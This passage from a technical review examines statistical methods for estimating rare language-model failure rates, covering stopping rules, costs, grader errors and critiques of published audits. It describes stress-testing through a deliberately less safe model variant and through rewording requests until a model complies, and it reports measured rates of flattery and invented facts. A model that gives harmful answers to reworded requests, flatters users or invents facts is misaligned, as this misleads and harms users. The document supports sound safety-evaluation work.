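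Even with the correct budget, a sample can miss the diffuse failures entirely. At λ = 0.1, a sample of 278,000 draws contains 2.8 diffuse failures on average, but 6% of such samples contain none. Those samples give an estimate of 0.0005 with an RSE of 0.2%. An auditor who planned for an RSE of 10% should treat one this low as a warning that the sample may have missed the diffuse failures.

### Deciding when to stop

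Instead of fixing n, the auditor might keep drawing until the reported RSE reaches a target. This favours runs in which the variance is underestimated, because they reach the target first. The estimate looks more precise as draws accumulate without a diffuse failure, until one occurs and raises the reported RSE, which prolongs the run.

Suppose the target RSE is 1% and λ = 0.1. A run with no diffuse failure reaches the target after about 12,200 draws, and 88.5% of runs contain none by then. These runs stop with an estimate near 0.0005 and a narrow interval that excludes the true rate, which is the early stopping that Choi and Glynn warn about. In the other 11.5%, the RSE jumps above 50% when the diffuse failure appears, and the run has to continue for about 28 million draws, after which its estimate is very good. The rule therefore requires a large budget only when a run has already drawn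 a diffuse failure.

A minimum sample size helps only if it is large enough for a run to find the diffuse failures. With a minimum of 100,000 draws, 37% of runs would still stop before finding one.

Stopping after a fixed number of failures works much better under plain sampling. With k failures the RSE is about 1/√k, so the auditor sets the relative precision in advance by choosing k and lets the number of draws, N, vary. Bai and Lam mention 30 failures as a natural stopping point, which gives an RSE of 18%. The simple estimate k/N is too high on average by a factor of about k/(k − 1), and using (k − 1)/(N − 1) instead removes this bias.

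The rule doesn't apply directly to weighted samples. With λ = 0.1, the first 100 failures take about 220 draws and almost certainly all come from A. The auditor should instead count failures outside A. Waiting for four of them takes an average of about 40,000 draws outside A. Their contribution to μ then has a relative error of about 50%, and since it is only a sixth of the total, this adds about 8% to the RSE of the whole estimate. If failures outside A are very rare, the wait could be very long, so the auditor also needs a maximum sample size.

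Some stopping rules guarantee a given relative error whatever the true rate is. One uses the coin-flipping method described earlier, in which each draw gives heads with an overall probability of λμ. If the auditor stops at the 100th head, after N draws, and estimates μ as 100/(λN), the estimate is within 20% of the true rate about 95% of the time. This holds even when the draws include very rare, large weights, because the coin flips replace the weights with a count of heads.

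The expected number of draws is 100/(λμ), which is 1.7 million for λ = 0.1 and 179,000 for λ = 0.93. Plain sampling needs 167,000 draws for the same guarantee, so with the coin flips, importance sampling no longer reduces the number of draws. Confidence sequences also allow safe early stopping because they remain valid at every sample size.

### Counting the whole cost

Draws don't all cost the same, so a fair comparison between methods has to include the cost of each one. A standard measure is

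efficiency = 1/(RSE² × cost).

Doubling the sample halves RSE² and doubles the computation, so efficiency stays roughly constant as the sample grows. MCNP's figure of merit is this efficiency, with computation measured in minutes of computer time. A proposal with twice the efficiency of another reaches the same RSE with half the computation. The auditor should calculate efficiency from a reliable variance, because the variance estimated from a typical run at λ = 0.1 would overstate efficiency by a factor of more than 2,000.

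L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that the average computing time per run can be misleading when run times vary greatly. With a fixed budget, there may be a high chance that no run finishes. This matters for agents because some of their runs take far longer than others. If the auditor discards unfinished runs and longer runs fail more often, the estimated failure rate will also be too low.

Fitting the proposal can take as many draws as the final sample. If an auditor of the made-up model used 20,000 draws to find region A, the λ = 0.93 design would need about 52,000 draws in total, and the reduction in draws would fall from 5.3 times to 3.2 times. Kim and colleagues fit their proposals in ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 draws each, so fitting takes between 5,000 and a million draws. They reuse these draws in the estimate and count the total as the larger of the fitting sample and the planned final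 sample. An auditor who draws a new final sample must count both, which can double the total. The method of Liu and colleagues avoids these extra draws because it needs no separate proposal.

Generating several answers per input multiplies the compute needed. Kim and colleagues take a majority vote of K answers to each problem but count each problem as one inference, whatever K is. This hardly affects a comparison with plain sampling, which also needs K answers per problem. But a budget of one million problems with K = 16 means generating 16 million answers.

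In other audits, each output counts separately and the auditor can choose how many to generate per prompt. Suppose that preparing a prompt costs u, generating and grading one output costs v, and the results for two outputs from the same prompt have correlation ρ. The most efficient number of outputs per prompt is

k = √((u/v) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If prompts are free, sampling one output from each is best. If a person has to write the prompts, each prompt costs ten times as much as an output, and ρ is 0.5, the best number is about three outputs per prompt.

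The cost of grading can reverse the ranking of the proposals. Suppose that each generation costs $0.01, an automatic filter flags every failure for free, and a person's time to confirm each one costs $5. Plain sampling costs about $1,670 for generation and $500 for the 100 reviews. The λ = 0.93 design costs $320 for generation but $5,600 for 1,100 reviews, and λ = 0.5 costs about $70,000.

If c(x) is the average cost of a case, including its review, the best proposal is proportional to P(x)·√(r(x)/c(x)). Cases in A cost $2.51 on average because half of them need a review, while cases outside A cost about one cent. The best design therefore draws 0.5% of its cases from A instead of 7%. It needs 58,000 draws and about 140 reviews, for a total of $1,280. This is 41% less than plain sampling costs, a much smaller saving than the factor of five found when counting only draws.

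### Matching the target to the decision

An RSE of 1% is wasteful if the decision would be the same at 20%. To **compare two models**, the auditor needs enough precision to tell their failure rates apart. On the log scale, the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is √(RSE₁² + RSE₂²). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the log of the true ratio has to be 2.8 times this standard error. If both estimates have the same RSE, each one needs

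RSE = ln(ratio)/3.96.

| Ratio of the two failure rates | RSE needed for each | Failures needed for each under plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 33 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 96 |
| 1.3 | 6.6% | 230 |
| 1.1 | 2.4% | 1,730 |

On one mathematics template, Kim and colleagues estimate failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Telling the first two apart by this standard requires an RSE of about 6.5%, which takes roughly 945,000 plain draws for gpt-oss-20b-low. An RSE of 22% is enough to distinguish the first from the third. If the auditor gives both models the same inputs and the models tend to fail on the same ones, some of the sampling error cancels and fewer draws are needed.

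To **show that a rate is below a limit**, the auditor needs the upper confidence limit to be low enough. The necessary precision depends on how far the true rate is below the limit:

- If the limit is 0.01, the made-up model will probably pass with 300 plain draws. They have an 84% chance of containing no failures, which puts the 95% upper limit at 0.01.
- If the limit is 0.001, about 39,000 plain draws give roughly an 80% chance of passing.
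- A model with a true rate of 0.0009 would need about 620,000 draws to have the same chance of passing the 0.001 limit.

When using importance sampling, the auditor should plan the evaluation budget with an upper confidence limit that allows for unseen failures with large weights. With the normal-approximation limit, the made-up model would pass a threshold of 0.00055 in most runs, even though its true failure rate is higher.

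The budget for ranking several models depends on the closest pair whose order matters and on the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, who compare three updates of a language model, note that three separate 95% intervals do not guarantee 95% coverage for all three at once. Ten models make 45 pairs, and dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.26. This takes about 2.1 times as many draws as a single comparison. If the auditor only needs to sort models into broad classes, such as one failure in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, an RSE of 50% may be enough.

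### When there are no failures

For a sample without failures, the RSE is zero divided by zero, but software may hide this. MCNP sets the RSE to zero when every score is zero, which looks like a perfect result on MCNP's scale. A single nonzero score in a large sample gives an RSE of almost 100%, so the first failure can move the reported RSE from the best possible value to the worst. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a standard error of zero as a property of the sample, not as proof that the true variance is zero.

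The auditor should switch to an upper limit in this case, as Kim and colleagues do for models that made no errors on a template in a million draws. They report an exact 99% interval from 0 to 0.00053%. That interval assumes plain sampling, which holds here because their fitting method leaves the proposal at its starting point, the uniform distribution P, until it finds a failure.

A target RSE also gives no stopping point for a system that never fails, because the required sample size, approximately 1/(μ × RSE²) under plain sampling, grows without limit as μ approaches zero. Under plain sampling, the auditor can use the rule of three to cap the sample size at 3 divided by the largest acceptable failure rate, and stop there even if no failure has appeared.

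## What published audits of language models show

Early work on rare language model outputs scored estimates against known probabilities instead of putting intervals on them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small models random inputs of eight kinds, including English and Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular rare token would be the model's most likely next token. Some methods used importance sampling over inputs, while others extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In two sets of results, the average error score was 2.2 to 3.3 for importance sampling, 3.8 to 4.9 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 to 6.9 for a constant guess.

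Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same design with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In this range importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, so its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's error score is

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided infinite losses by adjusting the estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

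Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. The best method depended on that penalty. Their own method, which moves simulated activations toward the rare output in stages, did best on two of three models when the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older extrapolation method could do best because it tended to overestimate. An auditor can avoid building the choice of penalty into a single number by reporting an upper confidence limit beside the estimate.

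### Arithmetic questions with stored answers

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, measured the coverage of their intervals using nine templates of school mathematics problems and three models. For each of the roughly 100,000 versions of a template, they stored 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 40 from gpt-oss-20b-low and 32 from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each draw, they picked a version, picked K of its stored answers at random with replacement, and took a majority vote, counting ties as failures. A draw needed no new run of the model, so they could take a billion plain draws for each reference value and 100 sample sets for each setting.

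The researchers fitted the proposal distribution by the cross-entropy method and computed 99% normal-approximation confidence intervals. They kept only settings whose measured coverage was within one percentage point of 99%, then calculated how many draws without importance sampling would give an interval of the same width.

The largest saving, 156-fold, was for Gemini on template 6, which asks how much fruit a farmer can harvest in a year. Gemini often goes wrong when it has to multiply 35 by 43. Kim and colleagues measure how concentrated the failures are in each slot by a distance that is zero if every value appears equally often among the failures and reaches its maximum if a single value accounts for all of them. The maximum is 59/60, or 0.983, for the number of fruits per unit of area, which has 60 possible values, and 8/9, or 0.889, for the size of the field, which has nine. They report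 the maximum for both slots, so practically all of Gemini's failures involve 35 × 43 when its answer is chosen by a vote among 16.

That product appears in 150 of the template's 81,000 versions. The overall failure rate is 0.0953%, so the model fails on about half of those 150. These versions closely resemble the trigger region of the made-up model, but there are practically no diffuse failures to limit the saving.

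The table shows selected results for the largest vote (24 answers for gpt-oss and 16 for the other models). The ranges cover λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The concentration is the distance for the most uneven slot.

| Model and template | Failure rate | Concentration | Saving | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, template 6 | 0.095% | 0.98 | 83 to 156 times | 0.3% to 0.4% |
| Qwen, template 6 | 0.31% | 0.88 | 12 to 17 times | 0.4% to 0.5% |
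| Qwen, template 0 | 0.061% | 0.90 | 14 to 16 times | 1.0% to 1.1% |
| gpt-oss, template 0 | 0.017% | 0.93 | 3.5 to 6.8 times | 2.9% to 4.2% |
| Qwen, template 3 | 0.93% | 0.47 | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 0.8% |
| Gemini, template 4 | 2.6% | 0.21 | 1.0 to 1.2 times | 0.6% |

Across all settings, savings ranged from 0.95 times (a slight loss) to 156 times, and RSEs from 0.22% to 5.05%, with most below 3%. Taking the vote over more answers usually increased the saving, because it removes occasional mistakes and leaves the consistent ones. For Qwen on template 0 at λ = 0.1, the saving rose from 3.7 times with four answers per vote to 16 times with 16 answers.

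Kim and colleagues conclude that savings grow as failures become rarer and more concentrated. The gpt-oss result on template 0 is an exception. Its failures are the rarest in the table and highly concentrated, but the saving is modest, perhaps partly because a round of 100,000 plain draws would contain only about 17 failures from which to fit the proposal.

The intervals are narrow enough to rank the models on a single template. On template 0, the three failure rates given earlier run from 0.0254% for gpt-oss to 0.0614% for Qwen, and no margin exceeds 0.0019 percentage points. The order changes on other templates, so a ranking by reliability depends on the mix of questions. With votes of 16 answers on template 2, Gemini fails 0.34% of the time, gpt-oss 2.6% and Qwen 7.2%, while on template 8 gpt-oss fails 0.16% of the time and the other two have no recorded failures.

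### Problems with the arithmetic results

Stored answers can replace fresh ones only if enough of them are stored. Suppose that Qwen gives the same wrong answer to some version 10% of the time. A vote of 16 fresh answers then fails about 0.006% of the time, because at least eight answers have to be wrong. But only 16 answers are stored for that version. By chance, four or five of them may be wrong, and resampled votes then fail much more often. Averaged over all the sets of 16 answers that could have been stored, resampled votes fail about 0.4% of the time, nearly 70 times the true rate.

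The reference value comes from the same stored answers, so the coverage check can't detect this. The check tests whether an interval contains the failure rate of the stored data, and the model's own failure rate may be lower. The problem is smaller for gpt-oss and Gemini, which have more stored answers than votes.

Storing answers also widens the interval for samples without failures. The upper limit of 0.00053% mentioned earlier applies to a million independent votes, but for Qwen on template 8 the stored answers are enough for only about 100,000 separate votes of 16 answers each. If none of those fail, the exact upper limit is 0.0053%, ten times as high.

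The coverage filter overstates reliability, as described earlier, because an interval with 97% true coverage passes such a check 42% of the time. It also relies on a reference value, which an auditor measuring a new model won't have, so the auditor can't tell whether their own setting would have passed.

Kim and colleagues also tried many combinations of fitting sample and final sample, and calculated each saving from those that reached a given width with the fewest draws. An auditor has to choose a combination in advance. For Gemini on template 6, they separately report a failure rate of 0.0953% ± 0.00137% from a million draws. That margin corresponds to an RSE of 0.56% and a saving of about 34 times, far below the published 156. The same calculation for Qwen on template 6 gives 17 times, which agrees with the published saving, so the discrepancy doesn't affect every result.

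It is also unclear whether fitting requires extra draws. The paper counts the fitting draws as part of the final sample, but its printed algorithm draws a completely new sample, which could halve the savings. At λ = 0.1 and the largest vote, four of the 17 model and template pairs save less than a factor of two, so their advantage could disappear. Reusing the fitting draws would avoid the extra draws but give a less precise estimate, because the first round is plain sampling and after five rounds the proposal has moved at most 41% of the way to the fitted distribution.

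Kim and colleagues compare normal intervals for the weighted estimates with Clopper–Pearson intervals for plain sampling. This slightly favours their method, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider. At an RSE of 1%, a plain sample contains 10,000 failures and its Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.2% wider than the normal one. More importantly, only the plain-sampling interval has guaranteed coverage.

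### Harmful answers to a single request

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe variant of the model and reweight them. They tune the variant's settings with the cross-entropy method on 10% of the 313 requests, then use the variant for all of them.

For each request and each of five models, the researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted draws with one from 10,000 plain draws. The two estimates were close for most requests, and the weighted estimates converged faster than plain estimates from equally few draws. The researchers also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts in reply to ordinary questions. Weighting helped more with flattery, which was rarer. Based on these comparisons, they claim that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws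 than plain sampling.

The comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 plain draws. By the paper's counts, this excludes 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Plain sampling is least useful for these requests, and an efficient method would matter most for them.

Leaving out cases where plain sampling found no harmful answer can also make a good weighted estimate look bad. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that 10,000 plain draws contain one, and when they do, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high. The comparison keeps these cases and drops the other 90%.

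The plain estimates are imprecise even for the remaining requests. Their relative standard error is about 32% at a true rate of 0.001 and about 100% at 0.0001. Agreement with them can rule out large errors in a weighted estimate but can't show that it is accurate to within 10%.

Angell and colleagues measure disagreement by the logarithm of the ratio of the two estimates. Because this is undefined when an estimate is zero, they replace any estimate below one in a million with one in a million. The choice of replacement value affects how inaccurate plain sampling appears. If the reference is 0.0001, a plain sample of 1,000 answers contains no harmful ones 90% of the time, and its estimate then appears to be wrong by a factor of 100. With a replacement value of one in 100,000, it would appear to be wrong by a factor of ten.

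The paper gives no intervals for its weighted estimates. Its only interval is a Clopper–Pearson interval for a plain estimate of 0.001, included to illustrate the noise in the reference. The upper end is misprinted as 0.00018, which is below the estimate; the correct figure is 0.0018.

Intervals would matter most for the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², so in a sample of 500 or 1,000 draws, the weights of all the harmful answers added up to a few billionths. The less safe variant did produce harmful answers, but the original model would almost never have written those particular ones. The original model may be much more likely to give harmful answers of a kind that the variant rarely writes. If 10,000 plain draws for this request contained no harmful answer, the upper limit would be 0.00037, about 74 million times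 the weighted estimate.

### Mixing models by token or by output

An upper limit for the weighted estimates requires a bound on the weights, and Angell and colleagues' way of mixing the two models gives only a very weak one. They draw each token from λP + (1 − λ)Q₀, where P is the original model and Q₀ is the less safe variant. This bounds the weight of a T-token output by (1/λ)ᵀ. Choosing one model at random for the whole output would bound it by 1/λ.

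For example, suppose λ = 0.1 and the variant gives every token of some harmful answer half the probability that the original model does. With token-by-token mixing, each token's ratio P/Q is 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.82, so the weight after 100 tokens is about 10²⁶. When the mixture applies to whole outputs, the weight is just under 10, because the original model writes a tenth of all outputs and the variant has almost no chance of writing this answer.

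Angell and colleagues also let the original model take over after a set number of tokens. Every later ratio is 1, so only the tokens before the switch affect the weight. With λ = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, the weight is at most 1,024. This limit is much lower than the one for a whole answer, but still too high for a useful guarantee with 1,000 draws.

Choosing the model once per output would be an easy change, because both methods need the probability of each output under both models. It would make an upper limit possible, but not a very low one. At λ = 0.5, a sample of 1,000 draws with no harmful answers gives a gamma upper limit of 0.0074, twice the limit from 1,000 plain draws. Estimates of one in a billion would still depend on the assumption that the less safe variant produces all the important kinds of harmful answer.

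### Resampling whole chains

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives intervals for its estimates of how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The sampler cuts a story at a random point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change depending on how much harder the story has become to read. Repeating this produces a chain of stories in which hard-to-read text is much more common than in the model's ordinary output. The researchers ran chains at ten levels, each of which favored such text more strongly than the last, and combined the results by reweighting.

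Neighbouring stories in a chain share much of their text, so they are not independent draws. The researchers therefore used a bootstrap that resampled whole chains with replacement. They repeated the entire analysis on each of 100 resamples and took a 96% interval from the results. Repeating the entire analysis is good practice because it includes reapplying the rule that discards chains that have not converged.

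The reported sample sizes imply only ten chains for each degree of preference. If the result were a simple average of ten independent chains, a 96% bootstrap interval would have about 92% coverage. Each chain also takes time to reach the distribution it should sample from, which introduces a systematic error. In some places, estimates from the full chains differed from estimates from half of each chain by about half the width of the interval. If the remaining systematic error is that large, coverage is only about 50%. The researchers warn that readers should take care when interpreting these intervals in terms of coverage.

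The bootstrap can't account for kinds of text that no chain reached. Some chains weighted strongly toward hard text got stuck repeating a few letters. If all the chains had got stuck in the same place, their estimates would have been close together and the interval would have been narrow.

### Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, estimate a new model's accuracy on a benchmark without asking it every question. They use the results of earlier models to predict which questions the new one will get right, then choose questions at random, favouring those that should be most informative. If N is the number of questions in the benchmark, pⱼ is the predicted chance of success on question j, q is the probability of choosing that question and z is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), each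 answer contributes

(average of all the predictions) + (z − pⱼ)/(Nq).

The second term corrects for errors in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In an idealised version of the problem, the best choice of q is proportional to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)). When failures are rare, this is almost the square-root rule for the ideal proposal. The method needs as few as one-fifth as many questions as uniform sampling for an interval of the same width.

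The guarantee in the title is asymptotic: the normal interval reaches its nominal level as the number of questions grows. In a footnote they calculate what a simple guarantee for a finite sample would cost. They draw 5% of their questions uniformly, so no weight exceeds 20. With 1,200 questions, the 95% margin is

20 × √(2 × ln(40)/1,200) = 1.57,

which is more than the whole range of possible accuracies. Sharper bounds may exist, as they point out, but the large maximum weight is the same obstacle as in the made-up model. An unexpected failure on a question with the largest weight can lower the estimated accuracy by 20/1,200, or 1.7 percentage points. That hardly matters if the model's accuracy is 70%, but it is 28 times a failure rate of 0.06%.

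The interval is for accuracy on that benchmark, with each answer treated as fixed, so it doesn't include the variation that would arise if the model answered the same questions again.

To judge the precision of a figure published by a developer, a reader needs at least the number of test cases. Kim and colleagues quote OpenAI's figure of 99.9441% without that number. One violation in 1,789 cases would give this percentage, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 14 to about 3,100 violations per million. So would 5,590 violations in ten million cases, with an interval of about 544 to 574 per million.

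### Errors by the grader

None of these intervals accounts for errors in judging which answers are failures. This is reasonable in the arithmetic audit, because a formula gives the right answer to each problem. But Angell and colleagues use another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that these mistakes can be systematic, so drawing more samples doesn't average them out.

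If the judge detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, the measured rate is, on average,

m = sμ + f(1 − μ).

Suppose the judge in the made-up model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000. Then m is about 0.0015, two and a half times the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

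Weighting makes individual false alarms more damaging. Under the λ = 0.1 proposal, a run of 10,000 draws includes about 1,000 harmless cases from outside region A, so it averages one false alarm with a weight of 10. About 63% of runs contain at least one such false alarm, whereas fewer than 10% contain a real failure outside A. The auditor can remove the most damaging false alarms by having a person check every flagged case with a large weight, which here means about one case per run. Finding failures that the judge missed is much harder, because a person would have to read the cases it passed.

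The auditor could instead estimate s and f from cases graded by people and solve for μ:

μ = (m − f)/(s − f).

For rare failures, f has to be known very precisely. To estimate an f of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.00006 (10% of μ), people would have to grade about 280,000 harmless cases, more than the 167,000 plain draws needed to measure μ itself with an RSE of 10%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a test for certifying models with an imperfect judge. The test controls the risk of a wrong certification at any sample size. The paper also works out when the test has more power than grading by people alone, and measures how much power it loses because the judge's error rates have to be estimated.

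False alarms could also affect Angell and colleagues' finding that most requests eventually get a harmful answer from some models. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would appear to get at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws. Their results for Olmo-3-7B suggest a much lower false-alarm rate, since 82% of requests to that model had no flagged answer. Even if every flagged answer from Olmo were a false alarm, the average rate would be only about one in 50,000, which would affect about 18% of requests. That is far fewer than the 74% of requests that had a flagged answer from Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison assumes the judge is equally reliable for both models.

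### A target distribution that differs from real use

A failure rate also depends on how P weights the inputs. Kim and colleagues make every name and number in a template equally likely, so 35 × 43 appears in one in 540 versions of template 6. If real users asked for that product in one in 10,000 such problems, Gemini's failure rate would be about 0.005% instead of 0.095%. If they asked for it in one in 50, the rate would be about 1%. The interval around 0.095% excludes both values because it only describes uncertainty under equal probabilities.

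An auditor who knows how real use differs from P can reuse the same draws to estimate the failure rate under the distribution of real use, P′, by weighting each draw by P′(x)/Q(x). If P′ makes some inputs up to ten times as likely as P does, the largest possible weight rises from 1/λ to 10/λ, so the interval widens. Waymo avoids much of this problem by sampling from logs of real driving. Developers with records of real queries could do something similar, but outside auditors usually can't.

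Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes in subject. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², but the estimate for one of its rewrites was 0.0015. Some of that gap may be error in the lower estimate, but plain sampling confirms that the wording matters.

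They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of requests exceed τ, then 100 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions agreed well with the results on the remaining requests, but this was an easy test. The 7,725 rewrites were divided at random, so nearly every original request had rewrites in both groups, and the "new" requests were mostly rewordings of ones already measured. Both groups' probabilities also came from the same weighted method, so the test would not reveal an error common to both.

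A fixed distribution P doesn't describe a user who keeps rewording a request until the model complies. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each original request and 100 to its rewrite with the highest estimated failure rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewrites.
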